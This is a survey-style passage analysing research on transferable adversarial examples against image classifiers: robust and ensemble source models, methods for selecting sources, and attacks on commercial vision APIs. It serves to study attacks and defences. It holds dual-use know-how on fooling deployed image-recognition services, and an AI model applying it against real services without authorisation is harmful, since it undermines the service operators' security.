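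The main experiments in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* used nine attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended sources were the least robust, median and most robust models available for each dataset. The table shows how many points each type of source added to the targets' average error rate.

| Source | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
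|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | +71.4 | +2.5 | +33.2 | +1.7 |
| Least robust defended | +14.7 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Median defended | +20.9 | +9.0 | +8.2 | +4.2 |
| Most robust defended | +22.2 | +8.3 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

Defended sources transfer better than undefended ones to defended targets, as Awad and colleagues also found, but far worse to undefended targets. Among defended sources, greater robustness does not consistently improve transfer. The study's other experiment, with ten sources from a ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, also found no consistent link between a source's robustness and transfer. That experiment used only defended sources and targets, so it does not contradict the finding that defended sources do better than undefended ones against defended targets.

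The undefended and defended sources in this study also differ in architecture. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used standard and strongly robust versions of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, for their single-source attacks. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255 and counted a success when the target model's predicted label changed. Each cell below gives the success rate from the standard source, then from the robust one.

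| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 61.2% → 16.5% | 1.3% → 12.5% | 0.7% → 9.0% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% |

Across 11 attacks, including two that use several sources and query the target, robust sources lowered the success rate on the standard ResNet-50 by 35 points on average. On robust targets, they raised it by about 6 points.

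LGV is an exception. It trains the source further at a high learning rate, collects several versions of its weights, and attacks those versions. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of them and found that all had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Along with its robustness, the source had lost its disadvantage against the standard target and most of its advantage against robust targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security* found the same exception. Further training changes more than robustness, but this is some of the best evidence that robustness itself caused the poor transfer.

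Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 clean images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust sources than to those of standard sources, even when the architectures differed greatly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that gradient similarity predicts transfer.

Their robust targets also provide a small test of model size. A ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50 all had the same basic adversarial training. As the networks grew, AutoAttack's success rate at 4/255 fell from 50.5% to 43.8% and then 42.9%. Transferred MI-FGSM examples from a standard source succeeded on 1.3%, 1.7% and 1.3% of images, too few to show a trend. At 16/255 the transfer rates were 12.4%, 11.2% and 10.0%. Larger robust ResNets may therefore be slightly harder targets, but the base and large versions of ConvNeXt and Swin showed no consistent difference.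 In ARES-Bench's heatmap of adversarially trained models, by contrast, the more robust models were the harder targets.

### Dataset, budget and strength of training

In all four studies, a robust source works better than a standard one against robust targets. Their results for standard targets conflict, and the following differences between the studies could explain why.

| Study | Dataset | Attack budget | Adversarial training of sources | Robust sources against standard targets |
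|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | 2/255 per pixel | Somewhat better |
| Springer and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | ℓ<sub>2</sub> budgets from 0.01 to 5 | Much better if slightly robust, then declining |
| *On the Trade-Off* | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 8/255, 4/255 | RobustBench models | Much worse |
| Djilani and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | Strongly robust WideResNet | Much worse |

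The dataset is unlikely to be the main reason, although CIFAR-10's small pictures and ten categories could affect how well an attack transfers. *On the Trade-Off* found robust sources much worse on both datasets, and Djilani and colleagues' result comes from ImageNet alone. Springer and colleagues also found that slightly robust sources did better on CIFAR-10, though by less than on ImageNet.

The strength of adversarial training differs greatly between studies. The four robust sources of Awad and colleagues are only mildly robust by RobustBench standards, keeping 7% to 14% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. The least robust ImageNet model that Djilani and colleagues attacked, a ResNet-18, kept 25% under the stronger AutoAttack. Slightly altered copies of their robust WideResNet source averaged 51.5%.

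The training budgets are harder to compare with those of Springer and colleagues. If every one of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel image changes by 2/255, the total ℓ<sub>2</sub> change is

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3.0$$

on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Every change that the training of Awad and colleagues allowed therefore falls within an ℓ<sub>2</sub> budget of about 3, well past the peak that Springer and colleagues found for convolutional targets. At a budget of 3, however, the source's features still matched those of eight of the 12 targets better than a standard source's did, including all four transformers. They matched those of DenseNet-121, NASNet-Large, Xception and Inception-v3 less well. Awad and colleagues' modest average gain, with the largest gain on ViT-B/16, fits this pattern, though similarity between features is not the same as a fooling rate.

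The attack budget matters because fooling a robust network takes larger changes to the image. Attacks at 4/255 fail on about half the images or more even on the WideResNet source itself, and an example that does not fool its own source is less likely to fool another network. But momentum integrated gradients cut the accuracy of Awad and colleagues' robust sources to between 9% and 17% at 5/255, so attacks at 16/255 should fool those sources almost every time.

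The strength of adversarial training and the attack budget probably act together. A source with mild training and a large budget produces successful examples that target features many networks share, whereas a source with strong training and a small budget often produces examples that fool nothing, and those that do succeed may follow directions to which standard networks are less sensitive. Springer and colleagues provide the only direct evidence for the effect of training strength, because they kept the architecture, attack and budget fixed. None of the four studies attacked the same standard targets from sources of several strengths at both 4/255 and 16/255, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from training strength and how much from budget.

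## Choosing source models from a large collection

An attacker needs a lot of computation and many queries to fill in a hidden model's column of the matrix. The attacker must generate separate adversarial examples for each candidate source and test them on the target. Each test takes one query, in which the attacker submits an image and reads the label the target returns. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict which sources will work, either from a few queries or from properties of the networks.

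### Measuring transfer by distance

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet models, 47 from the timm library and one adversarially trained ResNet-50. The models come from 15 families, including DenseNet, MobileNetV2, XCiT and PiT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches in stages. They tested on 100 images that all 48 models label correctly.

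Maho and colleagues argue that the fooling rate is a poor guide to choosing a source. Fooling a robust source takes large perturbations, which will also fool almost any less robust target, even if they point in a poor direction. They instead keep only the direction of the source's perturbation and find the shortest distance along it at which the target makes a mistake. They measure this distance as the root mean square change in pixel value, as Yanpei Liu and colleagues did in 2016.

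They compare this distance with the results of white-box attacks, which need the smallest changes, and of query-based attacks, which see only the target's labels and get 2,000 queries each. If *D*<sub>wb</sub> and *D*<sub>bb</sub> are the mean distortions for these two kinds of attack, and *D<sub>st</sub>* is the mean for transfer from source *s* to target *t*, the score is

$$\tau_{st}=\frac{D_{bb}-D_{st}}{D_{bb}-D_{wb}}$$

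Maho and colleagues define the score using the areas between success curves, but for a finite set of images their formula reduces to this ratio. A score of 1 means the source's direction is as good as the target's own gradients, and 0 means it is only as good as the query-based attack. A negative score means the attacker would do better to ignore the source and use the query-based attack.

For example, suppose white-box attacks on a target need a mean distortion of 0.2 and query-based attacks need 10. Attacks from a source with a score of 0.5 then need a mean distortion of 5.1, and those from a source with a score of −0.2 need 12.0. Because the score uses means, a few images that need very large distortions can make it negative.

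Negative scores outnumber positive ones in the full 2,304-cell matrix for DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. A small PiT trained by distillation was a good source for every target, while DPN-68b, a convolutional network, was always a bad one. Model families also form visible blocks in the matrix, with exceptions. EfficientNet-B0 was a better source for the large MixNet than the medium MixNet was, and ConViTs transferred very well to Twins, a transformer family with a very different design.

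### FiT and its two inputs

For the selection experiments, Maho and colleagues removed every source from the target's own family, which left about 45 candidates per target. Their selection score, FiT, multiplies two quantities:

$$\mathrm{FiT}(s,t,x)=\mathrm{ModSim}(s,t)\times\mathrm{TransQ}(s,x)$$

ModSim measures how similar the source and target are by comparing the labels they give to 200 ordinary photographs, which the attacker submits to the target. ModSim is much easier to obtain than SAT, which requires adversarial examples in both directions, or gradient similarity, which requires the target's gradients.

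TransQ measures how well the source's perturbation of image *x* transfers to the attacker's other models. Its simpler form is the inverse of the average distortion needed to fool them. TransQ requires no queries to the target.

The two inputs correspond roughly to parts of the additive model. TransQ estimates the source effect separately for each image, and ModSim is meant to estimate the pair effect. However, ModSim is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture the asymmetry of transfer.

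The table gives average scores for three attacks. TAIG uses integrated gradients, and DWP attacks pruned copies of the source. The last column gives the scores for DI when it attacks three sources together.

| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP | DI, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| TransQ alone | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
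| ModSim alone | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.43 |
| TransQ based on success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 | 0.53 |

With DI and a single source, FiT closes 82% of the gap between a random source and the best one. TransQ alone closes 79%, and ModSim alone closes 50%. The 200 queries therefore add little once the attacker has tested each source on the other models. This suggests that a good source for one target is usually good for others.

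The comparison favours TransQ in two ways. TransQ can pick a different source for every image, while ModSim picks one for all of them. The comparison also excludes models from the target's own family, where similarity should help most. An attacker with a model closely related to the target might find ModSim much more useful.

The last row shows that attack success rates can be a poor guide to source quality. When Maho and colleagues based TransQ on the attack success rate instead of distortion, its choice of a single source was worse than random for all three attacks. Their argument about robust sources could explain this. A source can therefore rank well in an ordinary transfer matrix and badly on distortion.

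A photograph of a tram, with DPN-92 as the target, illustrates how much a bad choice of source can increase the distortion needed. The best source needed a distortion of 6.9, FiT's choice 7.5, a random source 33.3 and the worst source 128.7, which is about half the full range of pixel values. In the other example, the distortions were 5.6, 8.1, 35.9 and 87.8, in the same order. These are only two images, but they show why a random source can score below zero.

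FiT saves queries but not computation. To calculate TransQ, the attacker has to make adversarial examples on every candidate source and test them on the other models. This fills in a transfer matrix for the attacker's own collection, leaving only the target's column unknown.

### Comparing networks from the inside

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel asked whether similarity between networks' internal responses predicts transfer. They used two measures to compare 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet and SqueezeNet to DenseNets and RegNets.

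Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares two layers using their responses to the same set of images. For each layer, it computes how similar the responses to every two images are, then measures how closely the two sets of similarities agree. To compare two networks, Klause and Bunzel averaged CKA over all pairs of layers from the two. The averages varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

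An average over all pairs of layers includes comparisons between early and late layers, so they also devised Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages only over pairs at similar relative depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and separated the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families more clearly.

Neither measure predicted transfer reliably. Klause and Bunzel calculated four kinds of correlation for each source and each of 14 attack settings. They found some relationship for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets but none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack gave a consistent correlation across all the networks. Some of the highest correlations came from sources whose rates hardly varied between targets.

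They then trained a decision tree to predict the rate in each cell from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, holding back 20% of the data for testing. The table shows how often its predictions fell within one percentage point of the true rate.

| Attacks | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 74% | 96% |
| C&W | 71% | 91% |
| White-box attacks | 4% | 3% |

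For white-box attacks as a group, the tree had a larger squared error than predicting the average rate. The similarity score may have contributed little to its success with the other two groups. The number of layers can identify the target network, and because the test cells were chosen at random, the tree had probably been trained on other cells from the same column. It could then learn the target effect without using the similarity score. Leaving one network out of training entirely would test this.

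The success rates are puzzling because other studies found the opposite on three points. C&W appears to transfer at 92% or 93%, while untargeted PGD transfers at only 46%. Targeted PGD appears to transfer better than untargeted PGD. The large RegNetX-32GF appears to be the easiest target, and SqueezeNet and AlexNet the hardest.

These results would all make sense if the figures were post-attack accuracies mislabelled as success rates. That is only an inference, but it makes the paper weak evidence that large networks are easier to fool. The possible mislabelling does not affect the similarity results, because Klause and Bunzel used the absolute values of correlations, and predicting a rate is exactly as hard as predicting 100% minus that rate.

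### Three chosen sources or sixty-four random ones

An attacker can also use an ensemble of sources. Maho and colleagues found that three random sources scored 0.43 with DI, about as well as a single source chosen by FiT. Choosing the three with FiT raised the score to 0.64.

They also attacked the smallest XCiT with ensembles of up to 20 random sources. The score improved quickly at first, but adding sources beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The full set of 20 scored 0.47, while the three best according to FiT scored 0.56. That comparison covers a single target, and the difference of 0.09 is no larger than the typical variation in their three-source results.

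Chuan Liu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about large ensembles. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 sources and attacked seven targets, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, 100 images and five possible target labels, such as "cat" and "ship". With *K* sources, the success rate roughly followed

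$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log K+C$$

The slope α depends on the target's architecture and the chosen label, and *C* depends on these and other settings. Each doubling of the number of sources, *K*, adds the same number of percentage points. Going from one source to 64 takes six doublings, so if the total gain were 30 points, each doubling would add five. The first five points would require one extra source, and the last five would require 32.

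Chuan Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to test the law on untargeted attacks, because the rates at larger budgets soon reached 100%. The fit is also fairly loose. Its mean squared error corresponds to a typical deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, which could hide some flattening at the largest sizes.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The apparent disagreement comes partly from different comparisons. Chuan Liu and colleagues compared random ensembles with larger random ensembles, while Maho and colleagues compared a random ensemble with a chosen one. An ensemble of 64 random sources could well beat one of 20 random sources, and three good sources could also beat those 20.

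The findings conflict on whether random ensembles keep improving beyond five sources. Under the logarithmic law, going from 5 to 20 sources should help as much as going from 1 to 4, but Maho and colleagues saw almost no gain. The way the attack combines gradients may explain this.

Suppose that *K* sources have gradients of equal length and that the cosine of the angle between any two is *c*. The cosine between the average gradient and any one source's gradient is then

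$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

If the gradients are perpendicular (*c* = 0), this falls from 1 for one source to 0.5 for four, 0.22 for 20 and 0.13 for 64, so each step of a large ensemble attack does little to fool any one source. This is a realistic concern, because Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular.

Chuan Liu and colleagues call this problem gradient conflict. They found that MI-FGSM's success rose with the number of sources, but less than the law predicts. The clear logarithmic trend appeared only with methods designed to reduce disagreement between gradients, such as CWA, which looks for perturbations that several sources are all vulnerable to. Maho and colleagues averaged the sources' raw scores without correcting for this disagreement, which may explain their plateau, although the two studies also differ in their targets,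 goals and measures of success.

Random selection could also explain the logarithmic rise. Of the 64 sources, 11 are transformers or hybrids with attention. A random ensemble of four has a 46% chance of containing none of them, while an ensemble of 16 has a 3% chance. A larger ensemble is therefore more likely to include a relative of a target such as Swin. Some of the improvement attributed to size may come from a wider variety of architectures. Comparing ensembles of different sizes but the same mix of families would separate the two effects.

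None of these studies combined a well-chosen large ensemble with an attack method that handles conflict between the models' gradients. The results so far suggest choosing source models carefully when the attacker can use only a few, and adding more when compute is plentiful.

### How the pool of sources can bias a test

Several attacks query the target model and use its responses to adjust the ensemble as they run. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), for example, assigns a weight to each of 20 source models and updates the weights after each query. It reports successful targeted attacks after an average of three queries.

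Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, suspected that such results depended on convenient choices of sources. They list eight earlier methods, which used ensembles of three to 20 sources, and compare attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some settings the sources resemble the target, while in others they come from different families or the target is adversarially trained.

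Success depended mostly on which source models were in the pool. Success rates were much higher when the sources resembled the target than when they came from other families. With mismatched sources, the specialised methods did worse than simple baselines. A new method tested only with similar sources can therefore look effective because adversarial examples transfer well within a family (the family blocks in the matrix).

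Brau and colleagues also found that using queries to reweight the sources never beat a plain average. Checking whether an image had fooled the target, without changing the weights, worked better. This fits the results for ModSim in FiT, where 200 queries raised the scores by only 0.02 or 0.03. Attackers seem to learn little about which sources to prefer from a few of the target's labels, although the labels do confirm whether an attack has worked.

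### Four convolutional networks against a ViT

Adversarial examples made on several source models of one type can still transfer poorly to another type. In the February 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3), using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The examples fooled these four networks on 99.4% to 100% of images but fooled a ViT on only 32.2%.

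The first figures measure success on the source models, so they do not show how well the examples transfer to an unseen convolutional network. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) provides some evidence about such transfer. Its ordinary attack with four sources fooled VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 on about 78% of images, ViT-B on 29.9% and Swin-B on 33.9%. Dropping one source lowered the rate by 6 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and by 3 on ViT-B.

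The four convolutional sources helped against transformers. The table compares them with ResNet-50 alone, using fooling rates over all images. Visformer combines convolution with attention, and DRA retrains the source before attacking it.

| Source and attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Four convolutional networks, MI-FGSM | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
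| ResNet-50, VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Retrained ResNet-50, DRA | 75.3% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 86.4% |

The fooling rate on every target more than doubled when the number of sources rose from one to four, but the ViT remained the hardest to fool by about 20 points. Variance tuning on ResNet-50 alone fooled the ViT almost as often as the four-network ensemble did. CWA, one of the methods Chuan Liu and colleagues used to find their logarithmic trend, did worse than plain averaging here, with a rate of 23.9% on the ViT. With only four sources, the gradients may not conflict enough for CWA's correction to help.

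Adding source models barely changed the error rate of the adversarially trained target, which was 40.6% with ResNet-50 alone and 43.4% with all four sources. Even plain I-FGSM, which transfers poorly, gave 39.7%, so most of these errors probably occur without any attack.

### Why more sources of the same kind help only up to a point

A simple model of the gradients explains why an ensemble can improve transfer without removing the family blocks. Suppose that every source's gradient has three perpendicular parts. One is common to all networks, one is common to its family, and one is unique to the network. Let their squared lengths be *u*, *f* and *e*, adding up to 1. If the *K* sources all belong to one family and the target to another, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient is

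$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{u+f+e/K}}$$

Adding sources from the same family shrinks the unique parts but not the family part, however large *K* becomes. If every source comes from a different family, *f* is also divided by *K*. The table uses made-up values of *u* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.7, and none of the sources shares the target's family.

| Sources | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| One | 0.10 |
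| Four from one family | 0.15 |
| Four from four families | 0.18 |
| 64 from one family | 0.18 |
| 64 from 64 families | 0.30 |

In this example, four varied sources do about as well as 64 from a single family. All convolutional networks may act partly like one large family when the target is the ViT in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, since adversarial examples made with four different convolutional designs left most of its answers unchanged. The model accounts only for gradient direction, not for how the gradients change during the attack, so it explains the pattern but cannot predict actual fooling rates.

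It also helps explain why TransQ works. A source whose gradient has a large common part will have a strong source effect, which the attacker can discover by testing the source on other models, without knowing anything about the target.

Retraining a source model may increase what it has in common with the target. DRA continues training ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. Adversarial examples made on the retrained network fooled the ViT on 75.3% of images, more than twice the rate of the four ordinary convolutional networks. Transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs therefore depends on how the source was trained as well as on the two architectures, and a transfer matrix built from ordinary released weights can underestimate how well adversarial examples from a convolutional source can transfer.

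## Tests against commercial image-recognition services

Apart from Yanpei Liu and colleagues' small test on Clarifai, the experiments so far used targets whose architecture the researchers knew. A commercial service may use an unusual network, train it on private data and process each image in its own way. Yuhao Mao and colleagues tested whether findings from public models hold for these services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, presented at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

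The tests used four services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud). One task was to recognise objects from ten ImageNet categories, and the other was to classify the gender of people in photographs, which Google's service did not offer.

| Part of the experiment | Options |
|---|---|
| Source architecture | ResNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 |
| ResNet depth | 18, 34 or 50 layers |
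| Pre-training on ImageNet | Yes or no |
| Training images | Original, augmented or adversarial |
| Attack | FGSM, RFGSM, PGD, Step-LLC, LLC, DeepFool, UAP, BLB, CW2 |

CW2 is the C&W attack described earlier. BLB and DeepFool also look for small changes that fool the classifier, and UAP adds up DeepFool perturbations from many images. RFGSM takes a random step before the gradient step. Step-LLC pushes the image towards the least likely label in one step, and LLC does so in several.

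Mao and colleagues tested 180 settings with 200 images each, or 36,000 adversarial images per task. ResNets account for 162 of the settings (3 × 2 × 3 × 9), which leaves nine each for VGG-16 and Inception-v3, enough for one trained network of each design. The perturbation budget was 25.5/255, at which some noise was visible.

### Matching a service's labels to ImageNet's

A service returns several labels with confidence scores, and the labels differ from ImageNet's. For one picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. If only the top label counted, this result would be an error.

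For each category and service, Mao and colleagues chose a list of acceptable labels by hand from the responses to unmodified images. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and AWS, and below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun, which give low scores to many labels. An adversarial image counts as misclassified if none of the remaining labels is on the list for its true category. It counts as matched if any of them is on the list for the wrong category that the source model predicted. Both rates are fractions of all the adversarial images sent, and an image can be matched without being misclassified.

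The lists can bias the results. If the list for "baseball" includes "sports", the misclassification rate will be too low and the matching rate too high. A list that leaves out acceptable labels has the opposite effect.

The table gives average rates over all the ResNet settings.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
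| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

In a regression on the object results, the choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of attack explained another 24.3%. Pre-training and the type of training images together added 1.1%, and depth added less than 0.1%.

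The matching rates were all significantly above zero, which Mao and colleagues contrast with the earlier finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. However, a rate above zero is weak evidence of transfer when the lists are broad, because some unmodified images might also match. Zhang and colleagues later used the same code to test their own source models on AWS, and their results suggest that unmodified images do sometimes match. With a standard source model, doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the targeted success rate only from 23.0% to 23.8%. The untargeted rates were much lower, at 9.4% and 13.4%.

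### The ranking of attacks and the effect of noise

The ranking of attacks was one laboratory finding that held on the commercial services. On object recognition, FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 percentage points higher than PGD's and 12 points higher than C&W's, the same order Su and colleagues had found.

As in the 2018 matrix, part of the reason may be that the attacks change the image by different amounts. Mao and colleagues found that the misclassification rate correlated at more than 0.8 with the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. After they removed the part of the largest change that the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm predicts, the second correlation fell to between −0.04 and −0.07.

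They then tried random noise, moving every pixel value up or down by 25.5/255 and redrawing the noise until it fooled the source model, up to 1,000 times. The table compares the results with the regression's estimates of average FGSM rates for the ResNet sources.

| Service | FGSM (estimated) | Random noise that fooled the source |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 27% | 36.7% |
| Aliyun | 14% | 25.4% |
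| AWS | 14% | 16.5% |

The comparison is rough because the regression assumes that FGSM has the same advantage on every service, and because keeping only noise that fooled the source favours images that are easy to misclassify. Even so, the comparison suggests that many errors at this budget come from general damage to the image rather than from weaknesses that the source and target share. If so, differences between source architectures would be hard to detect with these tests.

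In laboratory tests, Su and colleagues found that transfer improves with a larger κ, the margin by which the wrong label must lead in the C&W attack, but raising κ often did not help against the commercial services. Success rose with the lead measured in probabilities (p = 0.002), but not clearly with the lead measured in raw scores (p = 0.303). This fits the earlier point that networks produce raw scores on different scales.

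### No dominant source architecture

Mao and colleagues found that no architecture was consistently the best source, whereas VGG had been the best in the 2018 matrix. Their evidence is a chart of the rates for ResNet, VGG and Inception under each attack, averaged over the four services. They did not report a significance test for this comparison.

The results are less even in their regression tables, where the estimated average misclassification rate is about 22% for a pre-trained VGG-16 trained on the original images, about 14% for VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, and between 12% and 13% for ResNets with the same kind of training. VGG-16 had a clear lead, but the other VGG models were only slightly ahead of the ResNets. The VGG-16 in the chart may have had different training, or the researchers may have run the two experiments at different times.

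Architecture could still affect transfer even though no single source dominated. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 against each other on three two-category tasks. Attacks worked much better when the source and target had the same architecture, even if their training images came from different search engines. One of Mao and colleagues' sources might likewise have done better against a service that used a similar architecture, but their chart averages over the services and would partly hide this.

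### When a medium depth was best

The effect of source depth varied between experiments.

| Sources | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | Services, objects | Both deeper networks 0.2 points above ResNet-18, with a standard error of 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | Services, gender | ResNet-34 below ResNet-18 by 0.8 to 0.9 points, and ResNet-50 by 1.9 to 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | A local VGG-16, objects | ResNet-34 better than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035) |
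| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 | Services, objects | VGG-16 above VGG-11 by 7.8 points (p < 0.001), the others within 0.1 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that depth has a non-monotonic effect, so a source of medium depth can beat both shallower and deeper ones. The p-values for the local target come from Wilcoxon tests, which compared two depths at a time across 18 matching settings, one for each combination of two pre-training options and nine attacks. The tests rank the differences between the two depths by size and check whether the positive or the negative ones dominate.

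A medium-depth model worked best against the services only in the VGG experiment. ResNet-34 had an advantage on the local target but not on the services' object recognition, and the shallowest ResNet worked best on gender classification.

VGG-16 had a large advantage over the other VGG networks. If depth were the cause, VGG-13 or VGG-19 would probably share some of that advantage, but both did almost exactly as well as VGG-11. There seems to have been only one trained network per depth, so this VGG-16 may have been an unusually good source. The small p-value does not rule that out, because all the VGG-16 observations come from the same network. Training several copies at each depth would settle whether depth matters.

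The finding is a reason not to choose the shallowest network available. It does not directly contradict earlier evidence that less complex sources are better, because complexity in that work meant how much the loss varies, not depth. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* also concludes that simple sources are not always best, but its evidence is unclear because its most effective source, ResNet-18, has the fewest parameters of the three architectures it tested.

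### A retest of how the source's training matters

Mao and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training had little effect on transfer. Pre-training lowered the misclassification rate for objects by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0, and it raised both rates in gender classification. They argue that "similarity" to the target is hard to define, because a more similar source should have raised both rates for objects.

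Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about augmentation and adversarial training when they tested their ImageNette sources on three of the services. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate at 8/255, then at 16/255.

| Training of the source | AWS | Baidu | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4% → 13.4% | 30.0% → 53.8% | 18.6% → 52.2% |
| CutMix | 8.0% → 10.8% | 19.4% → 35.0% | 12.4% → 29.2% |
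| Light adversarial training | 9.6% → 24.0% | 38.2% → 60.4% | 35.0% → 82.6% |
| Heavy adversarial training | 7.8% → 16.0% | 22.2% → 53.4% | 15.6% → 60.0% |
| SAM with a penalty on large input gradients | 11.0% → 28.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% | 55.8% → 93.4% |

As in the laboratory tests, CutMix made the source model worse and light adversarial training made it better on all three services. Heavy adversarial training made the source worse than the standard model at an attack budget of 8/255, but at 16/255 it was better on AWS and Aliyun and about equal on Baidu. This supports the earlier suggestion that the effect of adversarial training strength depends on the attack budget.

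The studies probably disagree because Mao and colleagues used milder augmentation, such as rotations, flips and small colour changes, and tested only one form of adversarial training. They also averaged over nine attacks, some of which barely transferred. In their regression, adversarial training did help on objects, but only by one percentage point.

### What hidden targets can and cannot show

Tests on commercial services can show whether patterns found among public models extend to unknown ones. Researchers can compare several sources on the same service. The target effect cancels, as it does in Su and colleagues' method for identifying a hidden model's family, so the comparison is valid even if the service's model is secret. Averaging over several services reduces the influence of any one pair effect.

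Differences between services are much harder to interpret, because the size, accuracy and architecture family of the model behind each service are hidden. A service could also combine several models. Google's misclassification rate was more than three times Aliyun's, but this cannot show whether larger networks are harder targets, or whether transformers are.

The success criterion also differs between services. The confidence threshold was five times as high for Google as for Aliyun, and a higher threshold discards more correct labels, which increases the misclassification rate. Mao and colleagues discourage using their results to compare the services.

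They conclude that a more accurate target can be easier to fool, because the services had similar accuracy on clean images but ranked differently under attack. This result doesn't address size, and it is weak evidence about accuracy because it covers only four services, whose measured accuracy depends on the chosen thresholds and label lists.

The tests are also old. Mao and colleagues do not say when they ran them, but their conference slides are dated 27 April 2022. Companies can replace the models behind a service at any time, and nobody can repeat the tests on the versions originally tested.

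### Later tests on services

Searches up to December 2026 found no newer study that compares source architectures and depths across several services. Recent papers usually test a new attack, often with one source model and few images.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the widest comparison of attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They note that Mao and colleagues used only attacks published before 2017, and they tested 23 newer attacks and PGD on Google Cloud Vision, with ResNet-50 as the source model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 images per attack. PGD succeeded on 55% of the images and the best attack on 94%.

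These rates are far above the 23% for Google in the 2022 study, despite the smaller budget, but Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label as a success. That would include a change from "Baseball" to "Sports", which Mao and colleagues would not count. Most of the attacks also had similar success rates, and with 100 images a rate near 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Attacks that train a separate network to generate the perturbations had the clearest advantage, and four of them succeeded on 80% to 94% of the images.

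*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that averages gradients from nearby images, as variance tuning does, but uses the previous gradient to choose where to sample. The paper reports the accuracy of four Chinese services before and after attack. The last two columns give the share of clean accuracy that each service retained, calculated from the paper's figures.

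| Service | Clean accuracy | Retained under VMI-FGSM | Retained under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44% | 19% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 73% | 34% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 49% | 22% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 49% | 30% |

The most accurate service, Alibaba's, retained the smallest share under both attacks, but four services with different label sets cannot establish a trend.

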